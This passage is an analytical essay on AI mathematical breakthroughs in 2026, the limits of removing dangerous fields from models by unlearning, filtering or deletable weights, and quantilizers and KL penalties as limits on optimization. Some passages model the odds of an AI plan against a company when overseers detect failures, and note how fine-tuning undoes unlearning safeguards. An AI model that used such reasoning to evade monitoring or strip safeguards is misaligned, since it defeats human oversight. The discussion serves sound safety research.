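In July, another counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, replacing (*x*, *y*) with (*x* + *y*², *y*) leaves every area unchanged, and subtracting *y*² reverses it. The conjecture was that if such a formula multiplies volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it has a reverse formula of the same kind. Anthropic's model Fable helped find an exception in three dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that the example is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. The search must therefore have been well guided, though finding one example doesn't require a new theory.

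In October, OpenAI's models produced the kind of proof that Gowers had been relieved not to see in May. They proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and a computer-checkable version followed a day later. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room you need to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The proof shows that AI can do more than find counterexamples. It doesn't show that the models invented a new kind of mathematics, because a proof can consist of known methods taken further.

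Wood warned that a famous success doesn't show how often AI fails. OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October gives a rough idea of the failure rate. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372, about 9%.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. The attempt still raised the share of zeros proven to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, AI proved a weaker statement, that all the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where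 they could occur (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. It took far more human direction than the unit distance proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that Alpöge had guided Claude through repeated attempts over several months. But Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). The proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

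Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The following day, the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

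Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Rubinstein checked both versions and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The original's length was therefore a poor measure of how many ideas it contained.

#### Whether it needed new mathematics

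In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians value this problem partly because they are fairly sure that solving it requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The first readings of the proof suggest that it recombines existing mathematics on a very large scale. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao sees much of the Langlands program in it, a project that links number theory to other parts of mathematics.

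The proof could still contain a new connection. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the argument to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Until people understand the proof, we can't tell how many hints an expert would have needed to find it.

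De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that these AI proofs do not. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it makes little difference to safety, because a plan can work even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians could accept an unreadable proof because a computer had checked it, but no similar check exists for a plan to cure a disease.

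### How the predictions did

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis described a "vague felt-sense" that all of language models' ideas were stale, and judged the models less creative than even a median human. This was a cautious remark, and it may have been right about the models of the time. But Ruthenis also wrote that a system unable to invent a new field of mathematics is "not much use", and that claim has proved wrong. The unit distance proof needed no new field, yet it settled a problem for which Erdős had offered $500, and Gowers would have recommended it to one of the top mathematics journals without hesitation.

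Ruthenis could reply that today's models have crossed the threshold of general intelligence, since developers have changed how they train them. The results in mathematics don't settle whether they have. The essay's example of definitive proof is a system that invents a new field of science on the fly, and nobody knows yet whether the Riemann proof contains anything like that. Ruthenis also grants that a growing stock of reusable skills might eventually amount to full general intelligence, but suspects that this route is "ruinously inefficient", a suspicion that looks much weaker now.

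Ngo did better when he guessed, in his 2022 list of nine tasks, that proving the Riemann hypothesis would not take a dangerous AI. It has since been proved without a catastrophe. But he also expected narrow systems to keep mastering hard fields, as they had mastered chess, whereas general-purpose models produced most of AI's famous results in mathematics.

Yudkowsky was also right that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. But he conceded this for a shallow, specialized prover, whereas Claude and OpenAI's models were trained on a great deal of text about people and can also write code and persuasive letters.

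This gives the pessimists some support. A model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, as you would expect if training finds general methods. So far, it has been easier to build an AI that is brilliant in many fields than one that is brilliant only at mathematics.

The order of events supports the optimists, because AI has done work at the top of a difficult field while people could still study it, correct it and switch it off. The progress on the Riemann hypothesis also came in stages, as Ngo's continuous spectrum would suggest, but the stages were close together. Anthropic announced Claude's failure in August, and Alpöge announced the proof about three months later. Some of his work with Claude may have overlapped with the earlier attempt, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how fast the model improved. Even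 so, anyone who had planned around AI that could improve bounds but not prove the hypothesis would have had very little time.

Forecasts would not have given much warning either. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. A developer who hopes to stop just short of a dangerous ability needs much better predictions than these.

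#### A canary

After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 15% is well below the level a typical bomb needs, but most of the enrichment work is already done. The comparison fits his 2021 position if the proof is a warning about what comes next rather than a danger in itself.

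The two sides dispute whether most of the work is done, and a proof in number theory can't settle that. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The hypothesis became a symbol partly because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude did nothing like this, but that is only mildly reassuring, because Bostrom was describing an AI with almost unlimited power and a single goal, whereas Claude worked with a mathematician who could redirect it at any time.

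### How isolated mathematics is

In the discussion of Ngo's list, DaemonicSigil suggested that a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis because the problem is isolated from the real world. Mathematicians have spent more than a century working out the consequences of the hypothesis, so learning that it is true would give an attacker almost nothing new. But the ability to solve such problems is less isolated from the real world than the theorem itself.

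Encryption relies on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly, such as finding the two primes that multiply to make a given 600-digit number. A fast method would be a discovery in pure mathematics, and an AI system would need no knowledge of people to find it. The method would still let whoever had it read private messages and forge digital signatures.

Anthropic and OpenAI discovered weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research on the subject. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They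 also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies have good reason to keep the details private, but this makes it hard to judge how serious the weaknesses are. A weakness is also only part of a harmful plan, since an attacker still has to obtain the encrypted data and use it. Still, the findings show that a search can stay within a field while its results have effects outside it. Unlike a chess program, whose search and results both stay on the board, a mathematician can work entirely with numbers and reach results that affect every bank.

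Cryptography is an even closer case of shared ability than the drug-design software, which produced toxic molecules after researchers reversed its scoring. Defenders and attackers of a code both start by asking how hard it is to break. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies.

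Defenders have already benefited. Some people had long suspected that the National Security Agency hid a backdoor in the unexplained numbers behind a widely used encryption standard. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that a Claude model had taken less than half an hour to trace the numbers to an ordinary random number generator. This origin makes a backdoor much less likely.

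The safeguards the companies describe limit what their models will help with, not what the models could work out, so they don't make a general AI mathematician a stable middle ground.

### What a proof doesn't test

Proving a theorem is planning under very convenient conditions. The planner knows the rules from the start, the rules never change, logic fully determines the result of each step, and a computer can check whether the proof succeeds. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence about a system's ability to search, but provides little evidence about how well it can model an unfamiliar situation.

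ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to test this missing ability. Its small games come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experimenting what each action does and what counts as winning. The benchmark compares how efficiently AI systems and people do this. A system that learned such games as quickly as people do could build a world model from very little experience. That ability is much closer to what worries the pessimists than recalling 50 years of number theory is. But the games don't include people who notice what the player is doing and try to stop it.

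Opposition matters because AI's strength in mathematics comes partly from its ability to keep trying. Tsimerman thinks that AI can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. Bloom also credits its persistence with approaches that a person might dismiss. A failed proof uses up only computing time, and the problem is unchanged for the next attempt.

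Suppose a plan against a company has a 9% chance of working on each attempt, about the same as the success rate in OpenAI's October release. If nobody ever notices the failures, enough attempts will almost certainly succeed. But if each failure has a one in five chance of alerting the company, which then blocks all further attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is only

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.2) ≈ 33%.

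If the company notices every failure, it falls to 9%. A real company would also learn from the attempts it caught, so later attempts would be less likely to work.

The results in mathematics do not show whether AI could carry out a plan lasting months against people who resist it. In the longest project, the Riemann proof, a human expert supplied much of the direction. The results also do not test the distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2021 between proving theorems and designing molecular machines, which he called "legitimately different orders of problem".

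Noticing failed attempts also protects people better in some areas than in others. Someone trying to break a cipher, or to find flaws in software that anyone can download, can often test ideas on their own computer as many times as they like without alerting anyone. These tasks share most of the features that made mathematics suitable for AI, so AI may well develop dangerous abilities in them long before it can outmanoeuvre a competent government.

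## Removing one field from a general system

The general models that solved famous problems in mathematics can also write code, answer medical questions and look for flaws in software. A developer who wants this breadth with less of the danger could use domain restriction, which means training a general model but removing one field, such as bioweapons. Unlike AlphaFold or a chess program, the model would still work in nearly every other field.

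The plan depends on where a model's ability in a field comes from. If it comes mainly from material on that field, removing the material should remove the ability. But if the model can learn the same ability from other material, the developer has to remove that too, and may soon be left with a model that isn't very general.

### How far skill spreads between fields

Technique seems to transfer more easily than facts. In the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model that practised combining text functions also got better at a number game, but only if it already had the basic skills for that game.

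The spread matters a lot in computer security, because writing software and breaking it take many of the same skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for a model called Claude Mythos Preview that it finished testing in April 2026, describes a "striking leap" in the model's security skills. Without human help, the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about. Largely for this reason, Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave it to organizations that maintain important software.

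Mythos Preview was also much better at programming than Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Mythos Preview turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into fully working attacks in about 70% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in less than 1%.

A large but unremarkable gain in programming could produce a dramatic gain in attacks. An attack takes many steps, so small reductions in the error rate can matter a lot, as Carl Shulman pointed out about long chains of reasoning. But the two scores could also rise together without one causing the other, since a developer can train a model for both.

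Claude Opus 5, a later model, is better evidence. Anthropic describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and thinks any skill it has there probably comes from general improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model matches Anthropic's stronger models on many tests but is weaker at cyberattacks, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If both are right, general training gives a model some skill in computer security, and specialized training adds more. A developer can leave out the specialized training, but the remaining skill comes with being good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

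A model can also learn a surprising amount from brief passages scattered through its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from English documents, a few of which quoted a little French. Removing a field therefore requires finding these brief passages as well as the textbooks.

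### Suppressing a field after training

Unlearning, the approach that takes the least compute, trains a model on everything and then removes its knowledge of one field. One leading method, RMU, trains the model a little more so that text about the unwanted field produces random internal activity, while its response to other text stays much the same. Another, circuit breaking, diverts the internal activity that harmful examples would normally cause.

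Models treated in these ways can do badly on tests of the unwanted field, but the knowledge comes back quickly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models protected by circuit breaking and trained them further on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology, and the protection soon stopped working. A company could remove the protection by accident while training such a model on its own documents. The treatment had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it, so several groups have tried to stop models from learning it at all.

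### Filtering documents

O'Brien's team wanted a model that knew very little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. They used a public exam as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with questions on related facts that are fairly harmless by themselves, such as how certain viruses spread.

The researchers first had a language model list telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest and remove those about the dangerous subject. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the final model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

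The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The exam had four answers per question, and always picking the longest would score 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer without reading the question. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the alternatives side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of reading, common sense and subjects other than biology.

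The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtering held up for the whole test, more than ten times longer than the best safeguards added after training. But each attempt took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop an attacker. The need for good text might. The exam and its accompanying collections of text, which also covered other fields, cost over $200,000 to make, and real weapons research would be harder to obtain. That would seriously hinder an angry person working alone, but not a government.

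### Filtering single tokens

Throwing out whole documents is wasteful. A long article on water-saving farms may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a filter has to keep the sentence or lose the farms. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their method had four steps:

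1. They took an existing tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked out 600 features that responded to medical text.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of those features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" would then count as medical, not just the last word.
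3. They used these labels to train a small classifier that takes account of the text on both sides of a token. It can tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer, and it is cheap enough to run on all the training data.
4. When training the final models, they either let the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

Replacing the tokens worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

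The slowdown was greater for larger models. Suppose ten times more computing power improves a filtered model's predictions about medicine only as much as twice the power would improve an ordinary model's. The slowdown then grows fivefold with every tenfold increase in computing power. If this trend continues, filtering should be more effective on bigger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

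A figure based on predicting text may also overstate the method's effect, since the filter interferes with that kind of learning. But the largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams. When they answered ordinary health questions in their own words, their answers were at least ten times less likely to be correct. One answer included the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". The researchers found no noticeable loss in the fields they wanted to keep, though their detailed results show a slight drop in biology, the field closest to medicine.

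Filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The models had apparently learned to recognize unfamiliar material. They were much worse at telling one medical specialty from another, so a developer couldn't easily use this method to make a model answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease.

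How hard it is to undo a filter seems to depend on how people measure it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge after token removal took 13 times as much text as restoring it after RMU. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien's team had found. The two teams compared filtering against different safeguards, and one measured predictions while the other used exam questions. The claim that filtering is ten times more robust has so far been shown only for particular models and tests.

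### Confining a field to removable weights

Both kinds of filtering rely on finding the unwanted material, and mistakes are inevitable. The classifier used by O'Brien's team can catch 98% of dangerous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to make mistakes matter less by letting the model learn the unwanted field in a part of the network that they could later delete.

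They reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. During training, text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. They switched the reserved part off for some of the other text, so that the model learned to work without it. The remaining text, which might include unlabelled biology, could change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

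This method tolerates labelling mistakes because once the reserved part of the network contains some biology, a new passage about biology mostly changes that part, even if nobody labelled the passage. The researchers tested this by training small models on stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

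The main test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. The method removed more biology than document filtering did at the same level of general ability, but the model needed about 5 or 6% more computing power than an ordinary one to reach that level. Restoring its biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. The original training data had contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have to reteach much of the subject.

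The method could also produce two models from one training run. A company could give the complete model to hospitals and laboratories it trusts, and sell everyone else the version without the reserved part.

### Facts and reasoning

All these methods remove a model's knowledge of a field but leave its ability to think. O'Brien's team tested filtered models on 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The models answered well when the prompt included the right summary, so they could still use information they read about the subject despite having lost the facts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with summaries in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness but didn't test for it.

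Finding an answer in a paragraph takes reading comprehension rather than planning. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. The danger grows with the model's ability to reason, since a strong model could work out what follows from a hundred papers together, which most people can't do. The experiments used weak models, so they probably understate how much a strong model could do if someone gave it back the removed facts.

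A strong reasoner might also rebuild a missing field without help, though how easily it could do so varies a lot by field. Nobody can deduce from general principles how easily a particular virus spreads between people. Someone has to do the experiment, and if the results are missing from the training data, the model has to find them elsewhere. By contrast, AlphaZero learned to play chess from the rules alone. Software is much closer to chess. A program's code contains most of what anyone needs to find its flaws, and a computer can quickly test whether an attack works. Filtering should therefore protect better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, at least until AI can run its own laboratory.

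Filtering seems even less suited to preventing unwanted behaviour. Other researchers who removed rude or hateful text from training data sometimes ended up with models that attackers could manipulate more easily. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.

This is only a hypothesis, but if true, it would limit how much domain restriction can do about the pessimists' main worry. Deception and planning against opponents appear across novels, history books, sports reports and office emails rather than in a single field, so a filter that caught every example would leave very little training text. Rathi and Radford suggest a smaller target: text about how people test and monitor AI. A model trained without it would have less information about how to evade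 its overseers, though it might still work some of this out. Rathi and Radford expect their results to carry over to this kind of text but haven't tested it.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried something like domain restriction in a commercial product. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't describe these efforts in the announcement, so they may have had little in common with the filtering experiments.

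| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Complete attacks on Firefox | 0.8% | 1.2% | 71% |

The programming scores come from The Decoder. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives the security scores for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.8 gives those for Mythos Preview. Programming improved by 11 percentage points, while the ability to reproduce known flaws stayed the same. At first sight, this is what domain restriction promises.

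But there are other explanations. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a one-point difference is about 15 tasks, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much through luck. Opus 4.6 was also within ten points of Mythos Preview on this test, which left less room for an ordinary improvement. Anthropic may also have devoted more of the training to programming work that doesn't help with security. Separating these explanations would require a second version of Opus 4.7, trained identically but without the efforts to reduce its cyber skills. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

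The Firefox test is also less encouraging than the table suggests. By Mowshowitz's figures, the share of attempts in which the model got part of the way to a working attack rose from 22.8% to 45.2%. Anthropic's later report gives 35.2% for Opus 4.7, which would still be a clear rise. One part of the model's security ability stayed level while another grew, so Anthropic at most slowed the growth.

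Security skills did not stay low for long either. The next version, Opus 4.8, reproduced 78.8% of the known flaws. It completed attacks on Firefox in 8.8% of attempts, about seven times as often as Opus 4.7, and at least partly succeeded in 68.8%. On a harder test, which required finding new flaws without hints, the two versions scored about the same. Mythos Preview remained far ahead. These scores show a system gradually acquiring the ability, not a stable middle ground, which would have to last longer than one product update.

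### One model, two releases

Anthropic relies much more on blocking requests than on removing ability. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1% of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 78.8% without them, and neither it nor Opus 4.7 made any progress in the Firefox test. The safeguards are classifiers that examine the model's internal activity during a conversation. They block almost all work that is nearly always malicious, such as writing a computer worm. By default, they also block work that has honest uses but could do great harm, such as turning a flaw into a working attack. They allow common tasks like looking for flaws, and security professionals can apply for an exemption.

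Claude Fable and Claude Mythos take this arrangement further. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for security and biology, while organizations working in security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic judged in its report on the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

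Fable is therefore a capable model protected by effective classifiers. Someone who stole its parameters could run it without the classifiers and would have something very close to Mythos, while someone who stole a filtered model would still have to teach it the missing field. Fable isn't a middle ground by the definition used here, because it still has the ability to plan an attack.

A classifier has a big advantage over a filter, though, because it can respond to what someone is trying to do. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both need a model that can find it. A filter removes that ability for both or leaves it for both, while a classifier can allow the search and block the attack.

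The two approaches also work well together. Rathi and Radford suggest selling a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users one with the removed material restored. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could restore the material without starting again, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. O'Brien's team suggests a cheaper version, in which the company keeps the sensitive facts in a separate database and connects the model to it only for approved users. This relies on a filtered model's ability to use facts in its prompt, which their experiment had identified as a weakness of filtering.

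### What removal costs in creativity

The filtering experiments found little loss outside the removed field, but they mostly measured it with exam questions and predictions of ordinary text. These tests show whether a model still knows its other subjects, not whether it can still invent something. The models were also too weak to make discoveries even before filtering.

Discoveries often draw on fields that look irrelevant beforehand. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, used advanced number theory to settle a question in geometry. A model trained without number theory might have passed every geometry exam and still had no chance of finding that proof.

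Removing one field can reduce a system's abilities well beyond that field. Suppose a developer removes 20 of the 1,000 skills in the earlier example, or 2%. An exam that tests the other 980 one at a time would show no loss. But the more skills a project needs, the more likely it is to need one that was removed. About 8% of all possible sets of four skills from the original 1,000 include at least one of the 20, as do about 18% of sets of ten. The skills a real project needs aren't a random set, so the loss would fall mainly on neighbouring fields. Removing knowledge of dangerous viruses could seriously harm vaccine research but would hardly affect bridge design.

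There are already small signs of this, such as the slight drop in biology in Rathi and Radford's models. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues found that filtering out only the articles labelled as biology made the model worse at predicting articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. O'Brien's team acknowledges that losing so much training data may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

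Without training a model, developers could roughly estimate how much ability it would lose by counting how many of AI's recent solutions to problems needed the field they plan to remove. A better test would give the same open problems to two strong models that differ only in the filter. Until someone does this, "no noticeable loss" has been shown only for exams.

Putting missing facts in the prompt restores some of the capability that the filter removes, but it helps some users more than others. Someone who already has a harmful plan knows which facts it needs and can look them up. A scientist who hopes a model will find an unexpected connection can't supply the right facts, because they don't know which ones matter. Removal may hinder honest researchers more than it hinders a well-prepared attacker. It protects most against people who wouldn't know what to look for, and against a model that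 might otherwise devise a new weapon on its own.

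## Limiting how hard a system searches

A developer could limit how hard a model searches for the best plan, instead of removing what it knows. A pure imitator does what a person would probably do, which is fairly safe but no better than the person. A pure optimizer picks the plan with the highest score, even if it scores high only because nobody thought to penalize its side effects. Some proposals let the developer choose a level of optimization between the two, in the hope that a moderate level gives most of the benefit with little of the danger.

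### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to adjust how hard a system searches in a 2016 workshop paper. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction *q* (measured by probability, not by number of actions), and picks one of those at random according to their base probabilities. It only imitates when *q* is 1, and becomes an optimizer as *q* approaches zero.

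MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making another fatal disease more common. An optimizer with a badly written goal might choose that plan, but people almost never would, so a quantilizer would be much less likely to choose it.

Taylor proved a limit on how much worse than imitation a quantilizer can be. Let *p*(*a*) be the base probability of an action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its hidden cost, meaning any harm that the usefulness score leaves out. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it has to divide their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. Its expected cost is therefore

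(1/*q*) × (the sum of *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*) over the actions it keeps).

If no cost is negative, including the discarded actions can only make the sum larger. The sum over all actions is the expected cost of imitation, so

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of imitation.

If each harmful plan has a cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a harmful plan. If that probability is 0.001 under imitation and *q* is 0.01, it is at most 0.1 for the quantilizer.

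The probability of a harmful plan reaches 0.1 only if every harmful plan is useful enough to be in the top 1%. If harmful plans are no more useful than others, the probability stays at 0.001. Pessimists expect it to be closer to 0.1, because they think seizing power and resources helps with almost any goal.

If the useful plan is so rare that *q* has to be one in a million, the bound becomes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is useless because no probability can be higher than 1. If harmful plans had a base probability of one in a billion, the same *q* would keep the probability of harm to at most 0.001. Adjusting *q* therefore helps only where useful plans are much more common in human-like behaviour than harmful ones.

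This seriously restricts anyone who wants new solutions to hard problems. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method beats plain imitation only if some actions are much better than average and still "pretty common". That condition probably holds for writing a good advertisement or fixing an ordinary bug, but is much less likely to hold for finding a cure that thousands of researchers have failed to find. A solution that takes 20 bits of hints, on Gowers's measure of proof difficulty, would need a *q* of about one in a million.

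However, a quantilizer can be original wherever people are often original, because the bound depends on the total probability of all the plans that are good enough, rather than on the probability of any one plan. For example, almost every poem that a person writes is new, and any particular poem is extremely improbable, but good poems as a group may not be.

Developers could also make useful plans more common by training the base model with RL, which can turn a rare combination of skills into a common one. But the model would then no longer imitate people, and developers would have less reason to expect harmful plans to be rare.

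#### Where to set the dial

The right setting depends on facts that the developer may not know. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs. Their base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005, and their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The developer can't see the true values and has to rely on a score that wrongly puts the two rarest outputs at the top. If the score ranks the outputs from the most common to the rarest, a quantilizer does as follows:

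| *q* | Outputs it chooses among | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | The four rarest | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | The three rarest | 0.79 |
| 0.04 | The two rarest | 0.36 |
| 0.005 | The rarest | 0.10 |

Moderate selection more than doubles the true value, but strong selection reduces it to below the level of imitation. The score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the score couldn't tell when to stop increasing selection.

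A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to ask an imitation-trained model for 100 plans and use the one with the highest score. A harmful plan can't be chosen unless the model proposes it, so the chance of choosing one is at most 100 times the chance that any single proposed plan is harmful. But someone could easily weaken this limit by asking for a million plans instead, which takes more computing power but no new training. A quantilizer is therefore stable only as long as the people who run it choose to keep the limit in place.

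#### Costs and repeated choices

The bound also fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of what people do causes 10 units of hidden harm and the other half brings 10 units of hidden benefit, so imitation causes zero net harm on average. With *q* at 0.5, the bound is twice that average, which is still zero, but a quantilizer might keep exactly the harmful half and cause 10 units of harm on average. *When to use quantilization* points out that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation offers any guarantee.

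Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and a person would take each one with a probability of 1/10, so the base probability of the whole plan is one in ten billion. But each step is fairly ordinary by itself, so a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 is certain to take all ten if each is the most useful step available at the time.

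Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would restore the bound, but the system would have to commit to a plan before seeing how the first steps turned out. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in worlds with a finite number of situations. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so computing a cautious policy isn't fundamentally harder than computing an optimal one. The real world has too many situations to list, so developers would still need an approximation.

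### The KL penalty

Developers who train language models with RL often use a different dial, which charges the model for departing from its base distribution. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* is the new distribution and *Q* is the base distribution, the divergence is

KL(*P*, *Q*) = sum over outputs *x* of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

The divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If training makes an output nearly certain when the base model gave it a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence, where the developer chooses β. In the ideal solution, each output's probability is proportional to its base probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), so a large β keeps the model close to imitation.

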